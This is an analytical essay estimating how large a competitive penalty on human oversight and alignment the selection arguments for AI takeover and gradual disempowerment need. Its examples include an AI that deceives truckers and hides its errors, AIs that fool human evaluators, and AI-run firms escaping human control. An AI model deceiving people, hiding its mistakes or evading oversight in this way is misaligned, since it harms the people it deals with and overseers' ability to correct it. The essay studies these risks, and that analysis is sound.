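# How large a competitive penalty on human oversight the selection arguments for AI catastrophe require

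## The selection argument and its premise about cost

Selection arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) hold that ordinary competition could make humanity lose control of its future, even without a single rogue machine. Companies, armies and governments that keep people in charge of their AI systems, or insist on systems that serve human interests, would lose ground to rivals that do neither. Eventually those rivals would control most of the economy and most of the weapons, and the more careful organizations would have little influence. The idea is nearly as old as Darwinism. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world".

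The modern versions of the argument depend on how much worse a careful competitor does, but they include no figure for this. The competitiveness penalty is the total disadvantage of keeping AI aligned (doing what the people it serves want) and under human oversight, compared with a rival that does neither. The argument is worded the same way whether the penalty is small or large, but a firm that gives up a tenth of a percent of its output for oversight may be able to do so for a very long time, while one that gives up half probably cannot.

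### Selection on things that are not alive

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) calls variation, retention and differential fitness. These mean that individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more successors than others. None of the conditions requires genes, so selection can also act on software. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer grew slow and incompatible with many sites, users left it for Chrome, and Microsoft built its next browser on the technology underneath Chrome. His essay for Time magazine, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), adds the example of social media recommendation algorithms. Platforms keep and refine the algorithms that hold attention and discontinue the rest, so the algorithms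 in use become more addictive.

AI systems easily meet the conditions for selection. Developers build many models and make new ones from old ones (by copying them or reusing their designs and training data), and users adopt some far more than others. The same reasoning applies to the organizations that use the models. Firms differ in how much they let an AI system do without human approval, and the profitable ones grow and are imitated by the others. Armies, similarly, study whoever won the last war. Writers on the subject tend not to keep these two levels separate, although different things spread at each. A disposition, such as a readiness to deceive, might spread among AI systems, while what spreads among firms is a policy, such as letting purchasing software spend money without human review. The competitive penalty on oversight arises at the level of firms.

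Biologists have a formula for how fast a trait spreads or dwindles, the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out compactly. Write $z$ for the trait, $f$ for fitness (the rate at which an individual leaves successors) and a bar for the population average. From one generation to the next,

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \text{average change between parent and successor}.$$

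The covariance term measures the effect of selection, which makes a trait more common when it is correlated with high fitness. The other term includes everything that makes successors differ from their parents.

Now let the individuals be firms of equal size, and set $z = 1$ for a firm that keeps human oversight and $z = 0$ for one that does not, so that $\bar z$ is simply the overseen share of the market, $x$. Suppose that in each period an overseen firm grows to only $1 - s$ times the size its rival reaches. The covariance works out as

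$$-\frac{s\,x(1-x)}{1 - s x}.$$

Lewontin's conditions hold whether $s$ is 2 percent or 50 percent, but the size of $s$ determines how fast the overseen share falls. If the market starts evenly split, one period of selection takes that share from 50 percent to about 49.5 percent when $s$ is 2 percent, and to a third when $s$ is 50 percent.

The other term also matters, because firms change their policies. Some drop oversight after seeing a rival profit from dropping it, and others adopt it because a law or an insurer requires it, or because of an accident. To hold the overseen share at one half against the 2 percent handicap, about 1 percent of the unsupervised firms (weighted by size) would have to adopt oversight each period, which a modest amount of regulation could plausibly achieve. But against the 50 percent handicap, a quarter of them would have to adopt it every period, indefinitely.

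### Three versions of the argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, bases his version of the argument on the claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. By "selfish" he means any behavior that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. In his illustrative story, a company checks its AI's work carefully at first, then drops the checks for efficiency after months or years without a correction. It then gives the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. He writes that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

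To explain why selfish systems should win, Hendrycks compares an AI instructed never to break the law with one told only not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has and a few more, so it should generally do better. This is a good reason to expect it to have an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on how often the extra options help, and Hendrycks allows that such a system may not break the law often. He also reviews the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature and concludes that they would fail between humans and AIs, because people will have little to offer in return once AIs far outstrip them, people share no kinship with AIs, and a group made up only of AIs would do better than a mixed one.

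In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells the story at the scale of whole industries. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flow and communications, recommends decisions, and turns out to be able to do almost all of a manager's job. Firms that decline to automate fall behind. The most automated firms strike deals faster, and those in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start trading with one another. Once robotic factories join them, they form what Critch calls the production web, a network of companies that needs nothing from anyone outside it. The human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to bring a legal case that the companies harm anyone. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are misaligned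 with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and the web gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or with the banks automating instead of dropping out, and the ending stays the same. He concludes that competitive pressure to produce drives the outcome, whichever company or machine carries out a given step. In the version where the banks automate, the pressure also reaches governments, because countries with loose rules boom and stricter ones either relax their rules or lose significance. One remedy he proposes is to reduce competitive pressure to a "tolerable level", but he says that level still has to be worked out for each industry. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the efficiency lost by preserving human values looked very small.

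*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the argument in which no AI system has to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without human work. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of American GDP, and pay for labor has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If machines do the work, that dependence disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little material reason to respond to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues write that firms that keep strict human oversight would face a "significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive, but they don't give a number for the size of that disadvantage.

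### The argument in five premises

For all their differences in plot, one can write the three accounts as the same argument.

1. Firms, states or AI developers compete for something they need in order to survive or to keep their influence.
2. Keeping AI aligned and under human oversight puts a competitor at a disadvantage.
3. The disadvantage persists, and the practices of those who escape it spread by growth or by imitation.
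4. The disadvantage decides who prevails before anyone changes the rules of the contest.
5. A world run by the winners is catastrophic for people.

Competition (premise 1) is the easiest premise to grant, though it is not inevitable. Hendrycks opens with an optimistic story in which one trustworthy laboratory dominates the market as Google has dominated search. He thinks this outcome is highly improbable. He also says unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could thwart natural selection, and he ends by urging such coordination.

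Premise 2 contains the first unstated number, the size of the disadvantage. As worded, any disadvantage satisfies it, even the cost of filling in one form a year, but the conclusion plainly does not follow from a disadvantage that small. Hendrycks comes close to conceding this. His lecture slides of the same title distinguish the argument from others about AI risk by calling it "a question of degree", and the paper leaves open how intense the evolutionary pressure will be. He expects it to be high if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if economic or international competition is fierce. Those are reasonable factors to consider, but a particular trait can have almost no effect on success even in a crowded, fast-moving market. Under Fisher's theorem, which follows from the Price equation when successors copy their parents exactly, average fitness rises in proportion to the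 variance in *fitness*. If supervised and unsupervised firms earn almost the same, their difference in policy adds almost nothing to that variance, however many firms there are.

Premise 3, that the disadvantage persists, would fail if the gap closed. A technique that greatly reduces the burden of checking could close it, and would spread through imitation just as a technique for doing without checks would. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also identifies an assumption in several of the gradual scenarios that technological progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. But imitation can also reduce oversight. Hendrycks expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger ones, and if they also copy a rival's lack of oversight, the practice can become standard across an industry without a single careful firm going bankrupt. In that case, firms' beliefs about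 the size of the penalty may matter as much as its actual size.

The other unstated number is a length of time in premise 4. The premise is true only if the time $T$ it takes to displace the careful competitors is shorter than the time $R$ it takes to notice the problem and pass a law, sign a treaty or agree on an industry standard. Since $T$ shrinks as the penalty grows, any estimate of $R$ implies a minimum penalty below which the argument fails. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that gain from replacing people will spend part of the gain on shaping law and public opinion, which brings them further gains and weakens the capacity to respond when it is most needed. Critch's competition between regulators has a similar effect. These are serious reasons to think $R$ could be long, or even that the response never comes. But both mechanisms require unsupervised firms or permissive countries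 to have already pulled ahead, and how soon that happens also depends on the penalty.

Most of the scholarly dispute has been about premise 5, especially Hendrycks's step from competition to selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are a bare minimum and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They argue that it resembles domestication more closely the more that foresighted people direct it, and that a breeder can make competition ruthless and still select for docility. They grant that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision would be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, draw a similar line between "breeder" settings, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and open "ecosystem" settings. Boudry thinks they overstate how near the ecosystem setting is, and their *Reply to Boudry* (2026)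 invokes the precautionary principle. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say regulators cannot use the distinction until someone makes it measurable.

Hendrycks answers the breeder objection in the appendix to his paper, arguing that people who nominally choose which AIs to copy are themselves competing, and so mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. That seems right, but how much competition limits their choices depends on how large a disadvantage their preferences create. Breeders could keep preferring docile animals if doing so reduced their income by one percent, but if it reduced their income by half, most would have to stop or leave the trade.

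### Cowen's request for a model

Within weeks of the paper's appearance, the economist Tyler Cowen made the general complaint that it relied on verbal arguments. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he said he could not see why Hendrycks found so much force in them. Evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models, and Cowen wanted to see one here, since the future of the world was supposedly at stake. He suggested two ingredients for it.

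Cowen's first ingredient was that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them. Users had preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor, and few employers want ruthless assistants, so AIs should evolve to please people, at least for a while. This benefit counts against the cost in premise 2 and could make the penalty negative. The other ingredient was the principal-agent contract, in which someone who hires another person sets terms that make it worthwhile to do the job properly. Cowen suggested that if AIs are indifferent to risk, people might get ideal results from them. If AIs dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat, and if they shirk altogether, people will stop investing in them, which is selection again. He limited both points to the early part of the process. Hendrycks worries about the later part, and had also noted that an AI can gain users by merely *appearing* useful.

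Formal models have since appeared. In Harris's model, each AI program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. Fitness need not rise over time, but it settles at the highest reachable level if it has a ceiling and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself. If fooling human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favors both ability and deception, which counts against Cowen's hope about AIs that please. Harris tentatively suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgment. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) is closer to Cowen's idea because it models people who preferentially restore the AIs that have helped them.

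Harris's theorems describe where a population ends up after unlimited time, with people controlling the resources throughout. The selection argument concerns people who may lose that control to less careful rivals, over a period short enough that nobody intervenes. The kind of rivalry also matters, because a company with loyal customers can survive for decades with a handicap that would lose a dogfight in seconds. To assess the argument, we therefore need to know how large a competitiveness penalty a careful actor must bear, for how long, and in what kind of contest, for its less careful rivals to displace it before people can change the rules.

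## Three costs that are often confused: alignment, supervision and withheld autonomy

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey that draws on Hendrycks's paper, describes organizations as under pressure to give people's jobs to AI systems, let those systems decide more, and supervise them less. But a company could do any one of these without the others, and each would save it a different amount. It could replace its bookkeepers with software and still have a manager sign every payment, or keep the bookkeepers and let software pay small bills unsigned. Getting the software to do what the company wants is a separate cost. The competitiveness penalty therefore consists of at least three costs, and measuring one reveals little about the others.

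### Definitions and baselines

The alignment tax is the extra cost, lost performance or delay of making an AI system aligned. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it relative to "unaligned AI" but doesn't specify which unaligned AI. A language model that has only been pretrained to predict text is unaligned, but few customers would want it because it hasn't been trained to help them. A careful firm's real competitor sells a system that pleases customers and has fewer ethical constraints. That system, given the same computing power and freedom to act, is the right baseline for the selection argument. The forum's entry credits Paul Christiano with two approaches to the tax: getting developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate, and reducing it, by making algorithms easier to align.

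The human-oversight cost is the wages, waiting time and errors that human checking adds to work the AI already has permission to do, minus the losses that checking prevents. Its baseline is the same system doing the same work unchecked. The prevented losses can be large. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which concerns AI agents that operate a computer, points out that people fix an agent's errors, contribute their own expertise and preferences, and adapt when the requirements change. If those contributions are worth more than the reviewers' time, the cost is negative and a firm that drops its reviewers will lose money. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of each decision degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and the firm then bears the wages and the waiting without preventing many losses.

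The autonomy premium is the extra results an AI system can achieve only when no human has to approve or follow its actions. It is measured against the same system restricted to actions that people can approve or follow. Some opportunities disappear faster than a person can read about them, and some plans are too intricate for anyone to follow. The human-oversight cost applies to work that still gets done, and the premium to work that doesn't. If a shipment leaves a day late because it needed a signature, the delay is an oversight cost. A firm may also never bid for same-minute orders because no signature could come in time, and those lost orders are part of the premium. More reviewers would help reduce the shipping delays but would not recover the lost orders.

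How much of the premium a firm gives up depends on how it supervises its AI. A person "in the loop" must approve the AI's action before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's view that these differ in kind, because the system produces no output without the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop stands outside the normal chain of events and corrects what it produces. A firm with someone in the loop for every action gives up the whole premium. With someone on the loop, the AI can act at its own speed, so the firm gives up only the part of the premium that comes from actions too fast or too complicated to watch. Many firms will probably mix the two, requiring approval for actions above a certain sum of money and monitoring the rest.

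### Leike's three alignment taxes

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax further. A performance tax is the amount by which the aligned model scores lower than the unaligned one on some task. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing, and pay for people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already made a similar division into performance, cost and date.

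Leike also proposes a way to turn a performance tax into money. Aligned models can often make up lost ground by using more computing power on each task, for instance by generating several answers and keeping the best. The tax is the additional computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it must always generate two answers where the unaligned model generates one, the tax is 100 percent. In general, if it needs $n$ answers on a fraction $q$ of tasks and one answer on the rest, the tax is

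$$T = q\,(n-1) \times 100\%.$$

A model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks thus pays 30 percent. (Leike puts this case at 40 percent, but that counts all four answers instead of the three extra ones.)

A 100 percent tax doubles only the computing bill, so a firm that spends 4 percent of its revenue on running the model would spend 8 percent. The tax is a much greater burden when the model itself is the product, and Leike thinks even 10 percent might be prohibitive in that market.

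The development tax depends little on model size. Leike judges that aligning a language model ten times larger or smaller than GPT-3 would have taken similar effort, so a developer with many customers can spread the expense across them. The time-to-deployment tax had fallen from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three by the time he wrote, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. He doesn't expect reuse to be enough in the long run, since more capable models will eventually need different techniques, especially for tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

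Leike's categories also show why a tax that would make a commercial product uncompetitive may be tolerable elsewhere. Suppose a developer uses AI to do the alignment research for each new model, and that without any tax the computing for this research would cost 1 percent as much as developing the model. A performance tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to 11 percent. The developer would notice the expense but may well accept it, because the research system doesn't have to compete for customers.

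### A worked example

Suppose a freight broker, a firm that finds trucks for other companies' cargo, lets an AI system make the bookings. At first the system is unaligned and unsupervised, and the broker earns $100,000 a week after expenses. Of this, $90,000 comes from ordinary loads and $10,000 from "flash" loads, which shippers give to whichever broker accepts within two seconds. The system pursues commissions by whatever means work, including misleading truckers about waiting times and hiding its own mistakes. Running the system costs $4,000 a week.

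The firm could switch to an aligned system that does neither of those things but has to generate two answers to make equally profitable bookings. This doubles the computing bill, which is a 100 percent tax on Leike's scale, and reduces earnings to $96,000.

The firm could also, or instead, have employees approve every booking. With either system, it would lose $10,000 by giving up the flash loads and save $3,000 because the employees would catch mistakes. Wages and delays would cost $13,000 with the unaligned system, because nobody can trust its reports and the employees would have to check each booking against the original documents. They would cost only $5,000 with the aligned system, which points out its own doubtful bookings.

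| Weekly earnings | No one approves bookings | Employees approve every booking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaligned system | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Aligned system | $96,000 | $84,000 |

The competitiveness penalty is the $16,000 difference between $100,000 and $84,000, or 16 percent. It consists of a $4,000 alignment tax, a $2,000 human-oversight cost (the $5,000 of checking less the $3,000 of mistakes it catches) and a $10,000 autonomy premium.

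Now suppose someone measures each cost separately, starting each time from the unaligned, unsupervised system. The alignment tax is still $4,000 and the autonomy premium $10,000, but the human-oversight cost comes out at $10,000. The sum is $24,000, half as much again as the true penalty. Write $Y_{as}$ for earnings, with $a = 1$ for an aligned system and $s = 1$ for a supervised one. The overestimate is

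$$Y_{00} + Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} = \$8{,}000,$$

which is exactly the checking that alignment makes unnecessary. The overestimate could also be negative, for example if an aligned system kept interrupting its supervisors to ask what they wanted.

Some evidence suggests that similar systems can need quite different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the READY evaluation, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. The comparison did not concern alignment, but it suggests that an accuracy score is a poor basis for estimating the cost of human oversight.

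If a law or an insurer requires approval of every booking, as in the right-hand column of the table, the firm earns $4,000 more with the aligned system, so its alignment tax is negative. Rules that require supervision can therefore give even a firm that cares only about profit a reason to choose the aligned system.

These figures cover only the firm's own earnings, because those determine whether it grows or shrinks. They exclude the money that misled truckers lose, and competition won't correct for that loss unless the truckers stop dealing with the firm or sue it.

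### Some hard cases

The broker with the aligned system and no one approving its bookings bears only the alignment tax, and it gains the same autonomy premium as its unscrupulous rival. It is careful about alignment but careless about supervision. Saying that it has "given up human control" is ambiguous unless we specify whose control, because the employees have lost theirs but the owners are still getting what they want.

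In the reverse case, a broker has people check a misaligned system. This broker earns the least of the four and depends entirely on the quality of the checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports a controlled study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific work. A firm in that position pays for human oversight and gives up the premium, and may still let through much of the misbehavior.

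A second AI that checks the first draws no wages and keeps up with it, so it adds nothing to the cost of human oversight and leaves most of the autonomy premium intact. The computing it uses is part of the alignment tax, since the firm is paying for a combined system that does what the firm wants. A checker that needs half as much computing as the system it watches adds 50 percent on Leike's scale. If the checker is misaligned, the firm pays the tax without getting an aligned system. Any time employees spend reading what the checker flags counts as human oversight.

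Weapons show most clearly why the autonomy premium should be a separate category. While a drone is in radio contact, an operator can approve each target, and the operator's pay and reaction time are a human-oversight cost. If the enemy jams the signal, the operator can no longer approve targets. The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons prohibits semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves when they lose contact. The autonomy premium is whatever a fully autonomous drone could have achieved during that time, and adding operators would not recover it.

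However, the directive doesn't forbid the fully autonomous drone. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often say it does. He describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the continuing lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

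### Which costs the selection arguments need

Hendrycks relies on all three costs. His law-abiding AI loses to one told only not to get caught because it bears an alignment tax. The company in his story drops its checks to save the human-oversight cost, which looks like pure waste once the checks appear to prevent no losses. It also hands its bank accounts over to AI to gain the autonomy premium.

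In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch's companies win mainly through the autonomy premium, because their advantage is speed. Speed explains why people drop out of the companies' operations, but not why the companies then use up the oxygen, since an aligned company could be just as fast and would not want to deprive its shareholders of air. Critch explains this through the companies' true objectives, which are large, opaque sets of parameters that training shaped for productive business practices. His story therefore also needs either an alignment tax that companies refuse to bear or an alignment failure that they don't notice in time.

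Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only the human-oversight cost and the autonomy premium, because machines could take over people's work, and with it their influence, even if aligning AI cost nothing.

The number that matters depends on whether they are right about that. Removing people from operations is catastrophic if the AI is misaligned. If it is aligned, removing them is catastrophic only if human influence depended on human labor. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone's influence does. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. An owner could stay competitive by letting AI systems make as much money as possible without oversight, so competition gives nobody a reason to let the AI systems keep the proceeds. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the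 leading states and AI companies would lose their power while truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He adds that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, given how flawed human decisions are.

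Kulveit and colleagues have a good reply: an AI can be aligned with an institution without being aligned with the people the institution is supposed to serve. A tax office's software, for example, may do exactly what the office wants without serving the public. Capital is also a less secure basis for influence than it looks, because owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but that wouldn't help if nobody needed human labor.

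Davidson concedes much of this. He accepts that states would have less incentive to look after citizens whose work has no value, and he expects power to concentrate among owners, executives and officials. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether those people would lose control too, which may make little difference to someone who owns no shares and holds no office. Davidson also sketches the version of gradual disempowerment he finds most persuasive, which requires a substantial alignment tax. In this version, firms gain a large advantage from AI that is mildly misaligned, flattering its users and playing down distant risks.

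In the freight broker example, if Davidson is right, the loss of control by *all* humans requires alignment to be a competitive disadvantage, and the relevant penalty is the $4,000 alignment tax. If human influence depends on human work, the relevant penalty includes the $12,000 that an aligned firm loses by keeping people in its operations. That loss is three times the alignment tax, and a law that let aligned firms operate without human approval would remove it but leave the alignment tax unchanged.

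### Levels, growth rates and delays

Each of these costs can take different forms over time, and a percentage alone doesn't show which. A level cost takes a fixed share of output but doesn't slow growth. If the supervised broker earns 16 percent less than its rival and both grow equally fast, it will still earn 84 percent as much as its rival in fifty years.

With a growth gap, the careful firm falls further behind every year. The gap, $g$, is the difference between the two firms' continuous growth rates. If the firms start out equal in size, the careful firm's size relative to its rival's after $t$ years is $e^{-gt}$. The handicap $s$ in the earlier Price equation example also compounded, because it applied in every period. It corresponds to a growth gap of $-\ln(1-s)$ per period, or about 2.02 percent when $s$ is 2 percent.

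A delay means that the careful firm reaches every stage $d$ years after its rival. If both grow at a steady rate $r$, the careful firm's size relative to its rival is $e^{-rd}$, which stays constant, so the delay resembles a level cost. The size of that cost depends on the growth rate. At 10 percent a year, a firm three months behind is only 2.5 percent smaller than its rival. If capability doubles every three months, the same delay leaves the firm with half its rival's capability. In a race to be first, the delay matters if it is longer than the firm's lead over the next competitor.

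One form can also turn into another. If firms finance all their growth from earnings, a broker that earns 16 percent less will have 16 percent less to invest, and its growth will fall from 10 percent a year to 8.4 percent. But if the owners accept smaller dividends instead, investment and growth can stay the same. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that, similarly, when AI helps to develop its successors, performance taxes can compound from one generation to the next. Delays can accumulate as well. If a rival needs twelve months for each generation, a developer that spends three additional months on safety once will stay three months behind, but one that spends them on every generation will finish four generations in the time the rival finishes five.

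## How a growth penalty compounds over time

Suppose careful firms and unsupervised firms each start with half of a market, and the growth gap $g$ between them stays constant. The careful group's size relative to its rivals' shrinks as $e^{-gt}$, so its share $x$ of the market follows

$$\ln\frac{x(t)}{1-x(t)} = \ln\frac{x(0)}{1-x(0)} - g\,t.$$

The logarithm of the ratio of the careful group to the other group thus falls by $g$ every year. It starts at zero, because the groups are equal, and reaches $\ln(1/99)$, or about −4.6, when the careful group has 1 percent of the total. The careful group therefore takes about $4.6/g$ years to fall from half of the total to 1 percent.

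| Growth gap $g$ (per year) | Careful share after 10 years | Years to fall from 50% to 10% | Years to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 47.5% | 220 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 22 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0.005% | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Biologists use the same formula for a mutant microbe that competes with its ancestor, and they call the difference in growth rates a selection coefficient. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, objects that many experimenters report the ratio of the two growth rates, although only the difference determines how fast one type replaces the other. The same mistake is easy to make about firms. "Careful firms grow half as fast" could mean that they grow 1 percent a year while their rivals grow 2 percent, or that they grow 50 percent while their rivals grow 100 percent. Careful firms would take about 460 years to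 fall to 1 percent of the market in the first case and about nine years in the second.

For the fall to happen within ten years, the gap must be about 0.46, which is very large by the standards of ordinary business. The careful group would have to lose 37 percent of its size relative to its rivals every year. If it stopped growing but didn't shrink, its rivals would have to grow by 58 percent a year. In an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, careful firms could only fall behind that fast by shrinking, so they would have to lose existing customers as well as fail to win new ones.

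The same percentage penalty on earnings can be nearly harmless or fatal, depending on how fast the economy grows. When growth is slow, even a large penalty can produce a small growth gap. If rivals grow by 10 percent a year, the gap for the freight broker that finances its growth from earnings is only 0.016, and the fall from half to 1 percent would take about 290 years. The gap is proportional to the rivals' growth rate, so at 100 percent a year the fall would take 29 years. For it to take ten years, the rivals would have to double in size roughly every three months.

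### The threshold depends on the deadline

A gap of 0.0001 a year would also reduce careful firms from half of the market to 1 percent, but it would take 46,000 years. Any positive penalty eventually shrinks their share towards zero if the gap stays constant, nobody intervenes and luck plays no part, though it can when there are only a few rivals. How large the penalty must be therefore depends on the date by which it must have this effect. If people need $R$ years to notice the problem and change the rules, the gap has to exceed $4.6/R$ for careful firms to fall to 1 percent before then. That threshold is 0.46 for ten years, 0.15 for thirty and 0.046 for a century.

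The starting and finishing shares matter less than the response time, because they enter through a logarithm. If unsupervised firms start with one ten-thousandth of the market, reducing careful firms to 1 percent takes $13.8/g$ years, three times as long as from an even split. If careful firms count as beaten at 10 percent of the market, the time from an even split is $2.2/g$ years. These choices change the answer by a factor of two or three, while plausible response times differ by a factor of ten.

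The assumption that the gap stays constant is more doubtful. Chevin describes two microbes that grow at different speeds but can reach the same maximum population. The difference in their growth rates shrinks to zero as they approach that maximum, so the slower one keeps whatever share it still has. Something similar could happen in a saturated market if careful firms can still make a profit at the going price. But if their rivals can make a profit at prices careful firms can't match, the rivals will continue to displace them.

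The gap can also depend on how common each type is. Customers might pay more for human review once it becomes rare, or automated firms might stop dealing with slower ones once they have enough automated partners. For this reason, Fink and Manhart (2026) caution in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* that fitness measures predict short-term change and not necessarily the final outcome. They also note that how fast a microbe grows by itself is not enough to predict how it will do against another in the same flask. Measuring two firms' costs separately and then comparing them could mislead in the same way.

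### A model in which people help the systems that help them

Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI extends this simple picture to include failures that hit many AI systems at once and people who can choose which systems to repair or reward. It starts from another remark in Butler's 1863 essay, that machines would probably treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them.

The model's basic unit is an "instance", a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. A lineage, such as one developer's family of models, is all the instances that share an inherited policy. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts a few months to a year.

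In a normal cycle, an instance that devotes all its resources to replicating itself leaves $m$ successors. An instance that devotes a fraction $c$ of its resources to serving people, such as through public health work, leaves only $m(1-c)$. Lo and Zhao call the first behavior self-directed and the second aligned. The aligned instance therefore has a competitiveness penalty of $c$ in every normal cycle.

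With probability $p$, a failure instead affects every instance in the lineage during the cycle, such as a fault in their shared model or an interruption in the energy supply. An instance then leaves successors only if people restore it or it can recover without them. People restore an aligned instance with probability $q$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-q$, so they restore both kinds equally often when $q$ is one half and never make a mistake when $q$ is 1. In normal cycles, they may also give instances extra resources worth a fraction $B$ of the normal yield, choosing which to reward with the same accuracy.

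An aligned instance receives $qB$ in rewards on average and a self-directed one $(1-q)B$. The rewards therefore cover the cost of alignment when

$$(2q-1)\,B \ge c.$$

If the expected reward for alignment covers its cost, aligned instances do at least as well in normal cycles and better after failures, so selection favors full alignment. If alignment costs 10 percent of the normal yield and people correctly judge whether an instance is aligned 90 percent of the time, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. If they are right only 55 percent of the time, the reward has to equal the whole normal yield, because unaligned instances receive it almost as often as aligned ones.

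Without rewards, selection can still favor some alignment as insurance. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an environment that rewards doing a task in 80 percent of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20 percent. Only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. A copy that always does the task succeeds 80 percent of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. A lineage that splits its copies 80 to 20 between the task and the rule grows fastest, even though each copy succeeds only 68 percent of the time.

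The same reasoning gives the most alignment that restoration alone can support. Suppose people never make mistakes, offer no rewards, and are the only source of repair. If a lineage takes the aligned action a fraction $a$ of the time, and each restored instance leaves $h$ successors, its average logarithmic growth per cycle is

$$p\ln(a h) + (1-p)\ln\big(m(1-ca)\big).$$

This is highest at $a = p/c$, or at full alignment if $p$ is larger than $c$. With a 2 percent chance of a shared failure per cycle and a 10 percent growth penalty, the best aligned share is 20 percent. So even AI systems that could not survive without people would spend 80 percent of their time on their own replication.

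Mistakes reduce the share further, to about 8 percent at 90 percent accuracy and to zero below about 86 percent. If people help indiscriminately, the share is zero no matter how much the AI depends on them, because every lineage benefits from a thriving human population whether or not it contributed. Butler's hope therefore depends on people distinguishing between machines as well as being indispensable to them.

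It also needs the machines to remain bad at repairing themselves. Let $\rho$ be a lineage's capacity to restore its own instances, as a fraction of what people can do for it. With perfect accuracy, the best aligned share becomes $p/c - (1-p)\rho$, which reaches zero at

$$\rho = \frac{p}{(1-p)\,c}.$$

In the example this threshold is about 0.20, so once a lineage can recover on its own a fifth as well as people could restore it, selection no longer favors any alignment. The ratio can rise because self-repair improves, or because a growing number of AI systems has to share a fixed amount of human help. If self-repair has to compete with alignment for the same resources, the optimal aligned share drops straight to zero as soon as a dollar spent on self-repair buys more protection than a dollar spent on serving people.

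Lo and Zhao point out that the ceiling $p/c$ depends on the length of a cycle. If failures arrive at a steady rate per year and alignment takes the same fraction of each cycle's resources, halving the cycle halves $p$ and leaves $c$ unchanged. The ceiling in the example would then fall from 20 percent to 10 percent.

### Fast erosion and slow adjustment

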